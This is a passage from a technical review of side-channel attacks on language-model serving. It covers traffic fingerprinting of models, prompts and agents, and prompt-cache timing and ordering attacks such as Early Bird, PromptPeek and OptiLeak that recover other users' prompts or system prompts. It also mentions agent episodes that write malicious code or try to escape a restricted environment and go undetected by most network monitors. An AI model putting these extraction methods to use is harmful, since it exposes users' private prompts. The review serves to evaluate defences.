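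This table uses one recording for each combination of model and prompt, 600 traces in total. The classifier identified 574 correctly with all features and 565 with only burst features. Without the rate features, it identified 584, ten more than with the full set. Differences of one or two percentage points between rows therefore mean little.

Models leave different traces because they generate text at different speeds and write different answers. Two of the ten, Qwen3-14B-Base and MegaScience-Qwen3-14B, have the same architecture, but MegaScience had further training in scientific reasoning. The classifier recognised all 60 traces from the first and 58 of 60 from the second. Since the two models are the same size, the difference probably comes from what they write. The classifier most often confused a Phi model and a Llama model, which have different architectures. Pouryousef and colleagues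 conclude that the traffic identifies a whole serving system, including its software and the model's training, rather than the architecture alone.

### Identifying the type of prompt

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each model to test whether traffic also reveals the prompt type. They used all 100 repetitions and the prompt-grouped split described earlier.

A classifier can use prompt length as a shortcut to the prompt type, without detecting anything else about the task. A summarisation prompt usually has to include the text to be summarised, and the median summarisation request was 1,388 bytes long, compared with 77.5 bytes for mathematical reasoning. A classifier that relied on this difference would fail on a user who pastes in a long mathematics problem or wants two sentences summarised.

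A classifier using only request packets identified the prompt type with 51.68% accuracy, against 16.67% for guessing. To keep the classifier from relying on prompt length, Pouryousef and colleagues left out all request packets and used 22 features of the response. Accuracy rose to 67.37%, so response traffic reveals the type of prompt even when the prompt's length is hidden. With both requests and responses and all 168 features, accuracy was 65.10%. The extra features may have led the classifier to learn the lengths of particular training prompts, which would not help with new ones.

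The response-only test isolates one source of leakage but does not model an actual attack, because a real observer also sees the request. Its results also varied widely between models. The standard deviation across the ten models was 11.24 percentage points for responses but only 0.81 for requests, as expected when every model receives the same prompts.

| Prompt type | Median request size | Share identified correctly (recall) | Share of guesses that were right (precision) | Most common wrong guess |
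|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 1,388 bytes | 79.9% | 75.7% | Logical reasoning |
| Code generation | 131 bytes | 52.8% | 58.3% | Mathematical reasoning |
| Mathematical reasoning | 77.5 bytes | 67.1% | 66.7% | Code generation |
| Logical reasoning | 146.5 bytes | 73.2% | 69.1% | Adversarial requests |
| Technical explanation | 283 bytes | 59.6% | 66.1% | Adversarial requests |
| Adversarial requests | 95.5 bytes | 71.2% | 66.4% | Logical reasoning |

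The classifier mistook code generation for mathematical reasoning 16.2% of the time and made the opposite mistake 15.1% of the time. Both tasks tend to produce answers with several structured steps. Of the 15 pairs of prompt types, these two had the most similar response features, mainly because their packets arrived at similar intervals, though the lengths of their answers differed substantially.

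Of the response feature families, timing gave the highest accuracy on its own, at 55.40%. Packet sizes alone reached 49.11%, but removing them lowered accuracy by 8.34 percentage points, slightly more than the 7.26 points lost by removing timing. Removing the total volume of the response made almost no difference, so hiding the length of an answer would do little by itself to hide the type of prompt from this classifier.

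The precision figures depend on the equal number of traces in each class. Consider an observer who wants to find adversarial requests. The table implies that the classifier wrongly flags about 7.2% of other prompts. If one prompt in 100 is adversarial and the other five types are equally common, precision falls to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.712}{0.01 \times 0.712 + 0.99 \times 0.072} \approx 9\%.$$

About one alarm in eleven would be correct, compared with two in three in the test.

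### Sixty prompts and 60,000 traces

Repeating a prompt 100 times shows how much the traffic varies when a model answers the same question again, but not how the model would answer other questions of the same type. Each type has only ten prompts, a small sample of the code or summaries that people request.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much independent evidence the repetitions provide. With N traces in groups of m, the effective sample size is

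$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. If ρ is 0, every repetition counts as new evidence. If it is 1, all repetitions of a prompt give the same result and the prompt counts only once. For each model, N is 6,000 and m is 100. Pouryousef and colleagues don't report ρ, so the table shows several possibilities.

| Similarity of repetitions (ρ) | Effective number of traces per model | Approximate 95% margin on an accuracy of 67% |
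|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | ±1.2 points |
| 0.1 | 550 | ±3.9 points |
| 0.5 | 119 | ±8.4 points |
| 1 | 60 | ±11.9 points |

Averaging over ten models doesn't remove this uncertainty, because all ten received the same prompts. Accuracy stays far above 16.67% even with the widest margin, so the leak is not in doubt, but its size on a new set of prompts is much less certain.

The paper's abstract reports balanced accuracy of 97.7% for identifying models and 76.7% for prompt types, but its tables report 95.67% and 67.37%. The current version does not explain either difference. The abstract's model figure may come from the full set of traces, since the table uses only one repetition in 100. This would not explain the difference for prompt types, because that table already covers every repetition and no set of features exceeds 67.4%. The table figures are better to cite because the paper describes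 how the researchers obtained them.

### Measuring leakage in bits

An accuracy figure depends on the classifier as well as the traffic, and a better classifier might extract more. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore also estimate mutual information, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about a secret. For traffic features X and model identity M, it is

$$I(X;M) = H(M) - H(M \mid X),$$

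where H(M) is the uncertainty before the attacker sees the traffic and H(M | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. With ten equally likely models, the attacker starts with log<sub>2</sub>(10) = 3.32 bits of uncertainty, which is also the most that any traffic could reveal.

The researchers estimated that features of the number of bytes in each response burst leak 3.02 bits. That leaves 3.32 − 3.02 = 0.30 bits. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, converts this remaining uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. If P<sub>e</sub> is the attacker's error rate, then for ten models

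$$H(M \mid X) \le h_2(P_e) + P_e \log_2(9),$$

where h<sub>2</sub>(P<sub>e</sub>) is the uncertainty about whether a given guess is wrong. The second term covers the uncertainty about which of the other nine models is the right one when it is. An error rate of 3.15% gives 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 bits. A lower error rate would make the right-hand side too small, so no classifier that uses these features could be more than about 97% accurate. The random forest reached 86.85% on new prompts.

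The same calculation gives limits for the other two feature families for which the researchers state a leakage figure.

| Response features | Estimated leakage | Highest possible accuracy under Fano's inequality | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes per burst | 3.02 bits | 97% | 86.85% |
| Gaps between packets | 1.68 bits | 74% | 59.4% |
| Rate | 1.25 bits | 64% | 31.65% |

The limits may be well above what any attacker could achieve, because Fano's inequality allows for the most favourable pattern of errors, which real data may not follow.

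These feature families differ from those in the earlier table. Packet-size features identified the model 87.83% of the time in that experiment but only 23.35% here, where the researchers used only responses and removed near-duplicate features. They attribute the low figure to the loss of burst structure, but the earlier packet-size family didn't include burst features either.

### Why accuracy and leakage can differ

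The researchers adapted their estimate from a method called WeFDE. Li, Guo and Hopper (2017) developed WeFDE in *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* for people who browse through the anonymity network Tor. They wanted an alternative to accuracy because accuracy counts every wrong guess as a complete failure.

Suppose an attack on ten models always narrows the choice to two but cannot decide between them. Its accuracy is 50%, and it has extracted 3.32 − 1 = 2.32 bits. Another attack is also right half the time, but its errors are spread evenly over the other nine models. It has extracted only 0.74 bits. Li and colleagues show that for n classes and an accuracy of α, the possible range of leakage through the classifier is

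$$(1-\alpha)\log_2(n-1).$$

Leakage can vary widely when attack accuracy is low, which is also when researchers are tempted to declare a defence successful. Li and colleagues found unusually high leakage from a Tor defence called WTF-PAD, and other researchers attacked it with 90% accuracy.

Measuring leakage this way requires an estimate of how likely each feature value is under each model. Pouryousef and colleagues started with 59 response features and used kernel density estimation to fit a smooth probability curve to each feature's values for each model. They calculated the leakage using 5,000 random samples. When two features carried nearly the same information, they removed one. They then combined the remaining features by assuming they were independent for any given model.

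That last assumption is questionable for traffic, where a longer burst usually contains more packets. Treating related features as independent can count the same evidence twice and inflate the total. Li and colleagues tried to avoid this by grouping related features and estimating a joint probability for each group.

The estimate also assumes that all ten models are equally popular. If one model handled 91% of requests and the other nine handled 1% each, the attacker would start with only 0.72 bits of uncertainty and could learn no more than that from the traffic. The researchers fitted the probabilities on training prompts but measured accuracy on new ones, so some of the gap between 97% and 86.85% may reflect the change of prompts.

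According to *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting* (2026), a poor choice of features can make WeFDE's estimates falsely reassuring, because traffic may leak through properties that nobody included. The 97% limit therefore applies only to the burst-byte features, and only if the estimate of 3.02 bits is right. An attacker using the complete trace might exceed it.

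### A possible constant in the server's messages

In the leakage results, the smallest burst from the server was nearly always the same size for a given model, whatever the prompt, and the ten models had eight different sizes among them. This pattern raises doubts about what the classifier has learned.

A single number like this could account for most of the result. If every trace from a model had its usual value, an attacker could look up the value and guess among the models that share it. The attacker would be right 80% of the time and gain 2.85 to 2.92 bits, depending on how the models share the eight values. The whole burst-byte family leaked 3.02 bits. For comparison, Li and colleagues found that no single feature leaked more than 3.45 of a possible 6.64 bits when they tried to distinguish 100 websites.

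A size that stays constant across different prompts is unlikely to come from the generated text. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that it could come from how the server streams text, ends an answer or adds metadata. For example, a message that contains the model's name would be longer for models with longer names. An observer could still exploit this on the tested server, but the signal might disappear if a provider changed its message format. Repeating the test with identical metadata for all ten models would show how much of the fingerprint comes from the models themselves.

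### Reworded prompts, randomness and more models

Pouryousef and colleagues also tested whether their fingerprints still identify models when the prompts or settings change. In one test they added instructions before and after each prompt while keeping its meaning. In another they changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is.

| Condition | Accuracy for ten models |
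|---|---|
| Original prompts and settings | 93.2% |
| Reworded prompts | 69.5% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 75.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 88.8% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 80.0% |

The baseline in this experiment is 93.2%, lower than the 95.67% in the main table, because the prompts were divided into four groups and the setup may have differed in other ways. The changes should be compared only with the 93.2% baseline.

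Rewording had the largest effect, which suggests that the classifier relied on more than a constant message size. Accuracy was higher at a temperature of 0.5 than at 0.3 or 1.5, and the researchers think the effect of temperature depends on the prompt and the answer. With so few prompts, some of the variation may also be chance.

The researchers describe rewording and temperature changes as lightweight countermeasures. Their experiment measures how well a classifier trained under one set of conditions works under another. An attacker who knew about the countermeasure could retrain the classifier on traces collected with reworded prompts or varied temperatures. Accuracy might then recover, so the fall to 69.5% does not reliably show how much protection rewording would provide.

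The attack revealed more about the model's identity when there were more candidates, even though it made more mistakes. Accuracy fell from 98.5% with five models to 92.2% with 20, while the accuracy expected from random guessing fell from 20% to 5%. By Fano's inequality, the attack's predictions conveyed at least 2.18 bits with five models and at least 3.60 bits with 20.

The researchers repeated the test with a simpler set of 35 features that summarises overall timing and packet sizes, and accuracy fell from 76.0% to 48.8%. That result alone might have led a reader to conclude that fingerprinting becomes impractical as the number of models grows. The comparison is good evidence for the richer features, but the test was still limited to a closed world of 20 models, so a trace from any other model would get one of the 20 existing labels.

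### Defences the dataset has yet to test

Pouryousef and colleagues argue that a defence which hides only packet sizes or only timing would leave the main leak open, because accuracy stayed near 96% in tests where they removed one feature family. But removing packet-size features from a classifier is different from padding the packets, because padding also changes the number of bytes in each burst, which was the strongest signal in the leakage analysis. Delaying packets would likewise change the duration and spacing of bursts as well as the features labelled as timing.

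The study doesn't test padding, token batching, dummy packets or other traffic shaping, so it can't rank these defences or show how much extra data or delay each would need for a given level of protection. Other researchers could simulate the defences on the public traces, as McDonald and Bar Or did with batching and packet injection on their own recordings. They would need to retrain the attack classifier on the altered traces, because one trained only on unprotected traffic could make a weak defence look strong.

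## Traffic datasets for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as web search or a code editor. After each step, the agent sends the result back to the model, which chooses the next step. One user request can therefore trigger many model calls, which an on-path observer sees as bursts of traffic separated by pauses. Padding every packet to the same size would hide the length of each piece of text but not the bursts and pauses.

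*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, by Yixiang Zhang, Xinhao Deng and colleagues, gives examples of traffic from agents that run on ChatGPT. A web search produces one burst for the retrieval and another for the summary. Image generation produces some text, then a pause, then a large burst. A plain text answer produces fairly even traffic.

An agent on the user's own computer exposes more to a network observer because its tools also use the network. *ANT* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) shows this with the coding agent Claude Code. When Claude Code searches the web, most of the traffic goes to the model's provider, which runs the search. When it opens a particular page, the observer also sees an address lookup and a download from that site.

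### Teams of agents

The second half of the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues covers teams of two to five agents working on a shared task. The observer tries to infer which of ten categories the task belongs to. Four categories (bargaining, research, coding and databases) come from MARBLE, the software that runs the teams. The researchers added six from other sources, including contract analysis, clinical reasoning and debate. Each category has 15 tasks.

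Every team ran each task under two forms of coordination. In the star topology, a central planner assigns the work and combines the results. In the graph topology, all agents talk to each other directly. The observer sees only the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model, not the messages between agents. All agents used the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, so differences between models could not reveal the task.

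The classifier was the same kind as before, and all runs of a task stayed on the same side of the split. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 10%.

| What the classifier could use | Graph | Star |
|---|---|---|
| All 247 features | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| 100 features of timing and workflow, without sizes | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| Traffic of one agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Traffic of up to four agents | 84.3% | 85.9% |

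Pouryousef and colleagues conclude from the second row that padding alone would not conceal what a team of agents is doing. The result supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the leak comes from the agents' coordination. The remaining features include burst duration, and a long answer takes longer to generate whether or not the agents coordinate.

Much of the accuracy in the first row may come from the length of the agents' prompts. Seven of the ten most useful features for the graph topology, and five of ten for the star, describe traffic from the agents to the model. In their single-prompt experiment, the researchers treated request length as a shortcut and removed it, but they did not run that test here. A contract-analysis prompt probably contains a passage of legal text, and a bug report has its own format, so the classifier may partly recognise the source of the task. Testing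 on new tasks from the same source would not expose this shortcut, but testing on contract questions from a different collection might.

One agent's traffic is usually enough to identify the task, which matters when an observer can see only part of a network. In a team of two, however, one agent is half the team. The researchers chose the visible agents at random and retrained the classifier each time, so the figures apply to an observer who has trained a classifier for that partial view.

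Accuracy falls much further when the form of coordination changes. In this experiment, a classifier trained and tested on the same topology reached 83.0%, while one trained on one topology and tested on the other reached 52.0%. An observer who collected examples of both topologies would probably do better than that, but the study doesn't test mixed training. It also uses the same model and the same software to run the team throughout, and changing either could affect the traffic as much as changing the topology does.

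The recordings come from a loopback interface, a virtual connection that a computer uses to send data to itself. The packets never crossed a real network, so their timing is cleaner than what an outside observer would see. The results without size features depend most on timing, so they are the least certain to hold on real networks.

The number of recordings is also unclear. The abstract and introduction give 2,838 executions, but the methods section gives 4,070 successful ones, of which 3,970 had valid recordings. The paper does not explain the difference. The abstract also reports task accuracy of up to 90.7%, which does not appear in the results. Its accuracies for models and prompt types differ from those in the tables too, so it may describe another version of the data. Either way, there are only 150 different tasks. If repeated runs of a task added no new evidence, the margin of error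 on an accuracy of 85% would be about six percentage points.

### AgentPrint and 50 ChatGPT agents

AgentPrint, the method in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, identifies the agent instead of the task. Knowing the agent can reveal something about the user, for instance if it specialises in diagnosing diseases. The agents are GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users have customised with their own instructions and tools. The researchers chose 50 tool-using GPTs from a popularity ranking, leaving out near-duplicates.

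These agents run on OpenAI's servers, so the observer sees traffic between the user's browser and ChatGPT but not the agents' tool calls. In a second setting, the observer also sees the browser's connections to other sites, such as pages the agent links to. The researchers automated a browser in Singapore and collected 7,311 traces from the 50 agents, using different prompts for each trace of the same agent. For each trace, they counted packets and bytes in each direction over 1,800 equal time windows and trained a neural network on the counts.

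They report the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

averaged over the agents. Guessing among 50 agents would score about 0.02.

| Traffic the observer sees | Only the 50 agents | Other agents included |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and ChatGPT | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| All the browser's connections | 0.866 | 0.848 |

The scores come from a live commercial service and show that agents with the same front end and provider can still be told apart. The researchers made similar agents harder to distinguish by giving them identical prompts, but they also made the task easier by writing prompts to trigger each agent's special functions and discarding text-only answers of under 500 characters. A casual question to a diagram-drawing agent would leave a less distinctive trace.

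The second column is labelled open-world but barely tests that setting, because the researchers added only 428 traces from 166 other agents, about 5.5% of the total. The 50 most popular GPTs had about 48 million visits by August 2024, and by October users had held more than 172 million conversations with all GPTs. Most real use therefore lay outside the monitored set, so the drop of one or two hundredths in the score is a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect in practice.

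AgentPrint can also distinguish five kinds of behaviour, such as generating an image or calling an outside service. The main text gives an F1 score of 0.924 for this, but the appendix gives 0.889, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

In a further experiment, the researchers inferred people's occupations from the agents they use. The correct occupational group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time for simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, and 69.1% of the time for 49 real participants. The real participants ranked the agents they would probably use at work, and the researchers added identification errors at the rate they had measured earlier, rather than recording the participants' traffic.

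The result for real people is weaker than it looks. Of the 49 participants, 33 were managers, technologists, or clerical and service workers. Guessing those three groups for everyone would have included the right one 67.3% of the time, though an attacker would need to know the mix of occupations to choose them. The method does improve on this baseline for the simulated users, where the same guess would score 51.7%.

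### ANT and the auditing of agents

ANT, published in October 2026, is meant to help an organisation check what agents on its network are doing without reading users' content. Li, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use the same methods to spy on users.

The dataset contains 3,114 episodes, each a complete run of an agent on one task. The agents are Claude Code with three different models, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They ran on two cloud servers, where the researchers captured all traffic in and out and kept the agent's own log of model calls and tool use. Each episode has labels at three levels:

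- risk, meaning whether the task is malicious or benign
- scenario, one of five kinds of work: programming and data analysis, general questions, scientific evidence, operating applications, and cybersecurity misuse
- behaviour primitives, the individual steps, such as a search or the reading of a file

The first two labels follow from the 20 tasks, most of which come from public benchmarks. For the third, the researchers cut the traffic wherever the log shows a new step and used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to describe each step from the log. They then clustered the 3,295 different descriptions into 47 groups. A check of 2,000 samples found no substantial errors in the labels. The groups are less stable, since repeating the clustering from other random starting points gave an agreement score of only about 0.51, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means agreement by chance.

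The researchers then tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods with network addresses hidden. Five classify single connections, and eight, originally designed to identify websites, classify whole episodes. All 13 predicted the risk labels with more than 90% accuracy. However, the test set has 189 benign episodes and 20 malicious ones, so a program that labelled every episode benign would score 90.4%. The counts and balanced accuracies below are calculated from the published rates.

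| Method | Accuracy | Malicious episodes found (of 20) | False alarms (of 189) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "benign" | 90.4% | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| AWF | 90.4% | 3 | 3 | 56.7% |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 | 0 | 60.0% |
| TFusion | 93.3% | 6 | 0 | 65.0% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 | 2 | 92.0% |

Seven of the 13 methods found fewer than half of the malicious episodes. Four of those seven caught nearly every attack on a website, which produces scanning and other unusual traffic, but none of the episodes in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a restricted environment. Those episodes look like ordinary programming to an observer. Deep Fingerprinting did much better, but because it was tested on 20 malicious episodes, its true detection rate could be from about 62% to 97%. If one session in 1,000 were malicious, about one in 13 of its alarms would be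 correct.

Accuracy on scenarios ranged from 43.1% to 72.7%, compared with 34.4% for always choosing general questions, the most common class. The methods often confused general questions with scientific evidence, since both consist of searching, reading and writing an answer. Retraining eight methods on only the model calls raised accuracy by an average of 5.6 percentage points, while removing the model calls and keeping everything else lowered it by 4.3 points. The agent's traffic with its tools therefore seems to hurt these classifiers' accuracy more than it helps, even though it contains some information of its own.

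Individual steps were the hardest to identify. Accuracy was between 35.5% and 46.2%, compared with 25% for always answering "search". Correct answers came almost entirely from the ten most common groups. Some errors probably occur because the labels separate similar actions, such as "api_probing", "api_inspection" and "api_query". The test also gives the classifier the boundaries between steps, which come from the agent's log and aren't available to a network observer. An organisation that had this log could read what the agent did without classifying its traffic.

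*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about finding unauthorised agents on company computers, lists other drawbacks of auditing through the network. The company needs a place to capture the traffic and a trained classifier for each agent and provider. The result is only a probability and doesn't identify the user or program that produced the traffic.

### Comparing the three

| Dataset | Observer sees | Label | Division of the data | Main result | Guessing |
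|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Traffic between a team and its model, on one machine | 10 task categories | Test tasks are new | 85.3–86.0% balanced accuracy | 10% |
| AgentPrint | Browser traffic with ChatGPT, with or without other sites | 50 agents | Random, with varied prompts for each agent | F1 of 0.824–0.866 | About 0.02 |
| ANT | All traffic of the agent | Risk, 5 scenarios, 47 groups of steps | Random within each task | 43.1–72.7% accuracy on scenarios | 34.4% |

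AgentPrint's F1 scores are not comparable with those of Pouryousef and colleagues, because the classification tasks differ. AgentPrint's best score of 0.866 is for identifying one of 50 agents. Pouryousef and colleagues obtained similar scores, 0.846 and 0.852 for their two topologies, for identifying one of ten types of task.

The task categories of Pouryousef and colleagues and ANT's scenarios are closer, since both describe the kind of work an agent is doing. But ANT's lower accuracy doesn't show that its agents leak less, because they use commercial models over a real network and two of the five scenarios overlap heavily. The way ANT splits its data, however, probably raises its accuracy. Each of its 659 distinct task instances appears in nearly five episodes on average, so a random split can put the same question in both the training and test sets, which Pouryousef and colleagues ruled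 out in their data.

It is safer to compare results within a study, such as those for one visible agent and for four, for ChatGPT traffic and for all browser traffic, or for two of ANT's 13 methods. Comparing results between studies would require new experiments. Both ANT and the benchmark of Pouryousef and colleagues are public, so researchers could train the same type of classifier on the model calls in each, keep all runs of a task in the same data split, and report balanced accuracy for both.

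## Attacks on shared prompt caches, compared on one serving engine

A co-tenant can learn what another customer has put in a shared prefix cache by sending its own requests and examining the answers, without having to capture the other customer's traffic as an on-path observer would. Researchers have published several such attacks, each with its own data and definition of success. Yan and Zhang later ran three of them on one serving engine to test a defence called Mirage, so their paper also provides a common test of the attacks.

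### Confirming a guess and recovering a text

A cache hit makes the response start sooner, so a co-tenant can confirm a guessed text by timing the response. The difference is easy to see with long documents. Song and colleagues built an application that summarises documents through DeepSeek's commercial service, using one account for all its users. They gave the attacker 200 known documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. The attacker timed one response per document, detecting 89% of the documents that another user had submitted and wrongly flagging 5% of those that nobody had submitted. Separating caches by account would not prevent this attack, because the attacker and the other user share the application's account.

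Recovering an unknown text is harder. The cache matches only from the beginning of a prompt, so the attacker has to extend the text a little at a time, and each correct token saves the engine very little work. Song and colleagues estimate the saving as

$$\text{time per token} \approx \frac{2 \times \text{number of parameters}}{\text{operations per second}}.$$

On an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, a one-token cache hit saves about 0.045 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.45 milliseconds for one with 70 billion. Ordinary variation in response times can hide differences this small. With the larger model, a single measurement detected 88% of one-token hits and raised false alarms on 10% of misses, an advantage of 0.78. Combining ten measurements raised the advantage to 0.987.

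The attacker also needs many guesses. Suppose the next word is one of 500 equally likely surnames. A yes-or-no test reveals at most one bit, so any method would need at least log<sub>2</sub>(500), or about nine, such tests to find the name reliably. A cache test checks only one surname, so the attacker needs about 250 tests on average. The attacker's guesses also enter the cache, and the engine may discard the victim's text to make room for them.

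An attacker who finds each next token with probability p and stops at the first failure recovers p/(1 − p) tokens on average. Song and colleagues report a token recovery rate of 89%, which would give about eight tokens. Their results are roughly in line with this. The most successful half of their 200 searches recovered 11.6 tokens on average, and the best recovered 81.

### Four attacks and their original tests

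Song and colleagues' Early Bird attack relies on response times. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PromptPeek, which instead uses the order in which answers arrive. SGLang, the engine it attacked, can serve waiting requests with the longest cached opening first. If an attacker submits several guesses together, the correct one may be answered before the others, which lets the attacker identify it without measuring fractions of a millisecond.

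*OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same signal but improves the guesses by training a language model on text from the victim's field. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) instead uses response times. According to Song and colleagues, InputSnatch attacks vLLM's prefix cache and requires the attacker to know the fixed template around the private text.

| Attack | Engine | Signal | Secret | What the attacker knows |
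|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Bird | SGLang | Response time | A chatbot's system prompt | Several hundred thousand similar prompts |
| PromptPeek | SGLang | Order of answers | A user's prompt or a template | Nothing, the template, or the user's input |
| InputSnatch | vLLM | Response time | Private text in a template | The template |
| OptiLeak | SGLang | Order of answers | A medical or financial question | The field, with training data from it |

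A system prompt is the set of instructions that an application places before every conversation. In Early Bird, the attacker wants the system prompt and can put it back into the cache at any time by using the application. An attacker who wants another user's prompt usually has to finish before the engine discards that prompt from the cache.

The three SGLang studies also differ in their servers, budgets and scoring:

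| | Early Bird | PromptPeek | OptiLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under attack | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Llama 2, 13 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion |
| GPU | A100 | A100 | Not stated in the main text |
| Source of guesses | Llama 3.1 8B, trained on similar prompts | The same model as the server's | Four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, trained on the field |
| Query budget | 80 guesses per token | Until the text leaves the cache | 500, 1,000 or 10,000 requests per prompt |
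| Other users | None described | Simulated, one request per second for every 250 users | None described in the main text |
| Counted as success | A recovered token | A prompt recovered, in some tests only partly | A whole prompt recovered within the budget |
| Main result | 89.0% | 95% with no prior knowledge | Up to 98.7% on medical exam questions |

The success row is the hardest to compare because the papers define success differently. Early Bird's 89.0% applies to single tokens. PromptPeek's highest figure, 99% for an attacker who knows the template, includes partly recovered prompts. OptiLeak counts an attack as successful only if it recovers the whole prompt.

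Prior knowledge and query budgets also matter when comparing these attacks. Wu and colleagues report that an attacker who knows the template can recover a user's gender, age, weight and height with a total of 60 requests. Early Bird needed an average of 111 requests to recover one token.

### Attack success rate within N queries

A measure for comparing attacks has to limit the number of queries, since an attacker with unlimited queries could try every candidate. Wang and colleagues measure the attack success rate within N queries, or ASR(N), and the average number of requests per token. The table shows their results when a 3-billion-parameter model generates the attacker's guesses, before and after the model is trained.

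| Questions | ASR(1,000), untrained | ASR(1,000), trained | Requests per token, untrained | Requests per token, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 37.3% | 55.3% | 42.0 | 21.6 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 3.0% | 31.0% | 628.5 | 208.7 |
| FinanceBench (finance) | 2.0% | 90.0% | 240.8 | 19.3 |

The untrained attacker stands in for PromptPeek's guessing method. That method's success depends heavily on the text, so PromptPeek's 95% on ordinary chat prompts may not carry over to specialist questions. OptiLeak's headline 12.48-fold improvement comes from FinanceBench, while the improvement is about threefold on PubMedQA and twofold on MedQA. Judging by the percentages, the FinanceBench test set seems to have only about 50 questions.

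Training on the wrong field made the attack less efficient. After training on financial questions, the attacker needed 51.9 requests per token on MedQA, more than with no training. After training on PubMedQA, it needed 30.3. A result for an attacker with "domain knowledge" therefore means little unless the study reports how closely the training data matched the victim's text.

Studies also need to define what counts as a query. Song and colleagues' 111 requests correspond to 5.57 guesses, because they took ten measurements and ten comparison measurements for each guess. OptiLeak sends each group of guesses with filler requests that make the order visible, and the published counts probably leave these out. A budget of 1,000 queries could therefore mean about 50 guesses in one study and 1,000 in another.

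### Three attacks on one engine

Yan and Zhang tested Early Bird, InputSnatch and OptiLeak on SGLang with Nvidia A40 GPUs. They wrote 500 medical prompts that combine names from US census lists, conditions from a public medical dataset and a shared system prompt. They attacked three models from the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families.

Their N counts candidates, which removes one source of confusion. The targets still differ:

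- Early Bird looks for one token in a pool of 467.
- InputSnatch looks for a name and a condition, with 500 possibilities for each.
- OptiLeak looks for one sensitive token among the 10,000 that its guessing model ranks highest.

Choosing at random would succeed about 0.2% of the time for Early Bird, 0.0004% for InputSnatch and 0.01% for OptiLeak. Without a defence, all three did far better on the two larger models:

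| Model | Early Bird, N = 100 | Early Bird, N = 1,000 | InputSnatch | OptiLeak, N = 100 | OptiLeak, N = 1,000 | OptiLeak, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 14 billion | 21.6% | 92.4% | 59.4% | 25.5% | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 8.2% | 33.4% | 34.2% | 29.2% | 48.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion | 2.2% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 24.1% | 38.9% | 67.6% |

The clearest result is that attacks based on response time weaken as the model gets smaller, while the attack based on order works about as well on the smallest model as on the largest. A small model needs so little time for each token that noise hides the time saved by a cache hit. The original papers could not have shown this difference, since Early Bird attacked a model with 70 billion parameters and OptiLeak one with 3 billion.

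The table doesn't show which attack is strongest. Finding one token in a pool of 467 is a different task from finding a name and a condition, so 92.4% and 59.4% can't be compared directly. OptiLeak's figures also can't replace the original ones, because Wang and colleagues counted whole prompts, while Yan and Zhang counted single token positions, choosing the sensitive ones, which are hard to guess.

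Early Bird runs out of candidates after 467, so its results for 1,000 and 10,000 queries are identical. InputSnatch has one result covering all budgets from 100 to 10,000 queries. That result probably describes the complete search, since testing 500 names and then 500 conditions would take up to 1,000 queries.

Early Bird's results for N = 100 suggest that its guesses came in nearly random order. A random choice of 100 candidates out of 467 contains the right one 21.4% of the time. Multiplying this by the success rate of the full search gives 19.8%, 7.2% and 1.3% for the three models, close to the measured 21.6%, 8.2% and 2.2%. The original attack used a trained model to put likely tokens first, and that advantage is almost absent here.

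For OptiLeak, Yan and Zhang tested only the group of up to 50 candidates that contained the right answer. A real attacker would first have to test all the earlier groups, as many as 199, without a false alarm and before the text left the cache. If even 1% of the wrong groups raised a false alarm, the chance of testing 199 of them without one would be about 14%. The results for N = 10,000 are therefore optimistic for the attacker.

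### How Mirage hides a cache hit

The simplest defence is isolation, which stops customers from reusing each other's cached text. Yan and Zhang tested two forms, separate caches and cache salting. They also tested SafeKV, which isolates only text that a classifier labels as sensitive.

Mirage keeps the shared cache but changes when the customer receives the answer. It relies on the fact that an attacker has to try many different continuations of the same opening, which ordinary users seldom do in quick succession. Mirage keeps a score for each sensitive opening and raises it whenever a request continues that opening in a new way. In the main configuration the score is

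$$S_{\text{new}} = 0.995^{\Delta t} \, S_{\text{old}} + 1,$$

where Δt is the number of seconds since the previous request. An exact repeat adds nothing. When the score exceeds 1, Mirage starts delaying answers.

The delay has to make a hit look like a miss. Mirage estimates how long recent misses took and chooses a target τ near the slow end of that range. If the first token is ready after t seconds, Mirage holds back the whole answer by

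$$\Delta = \max(0, \tau - t).$$

Mirage delays each later token by the same amount as the first, so the gaps between tokens stay natural. If it delayed only the first token, the next few would arrive in a burst. To stop attacks based on order, Mirage also releases simultaneous answers to prompts with the same opening in random order. The GPU runs at full speed throughout.

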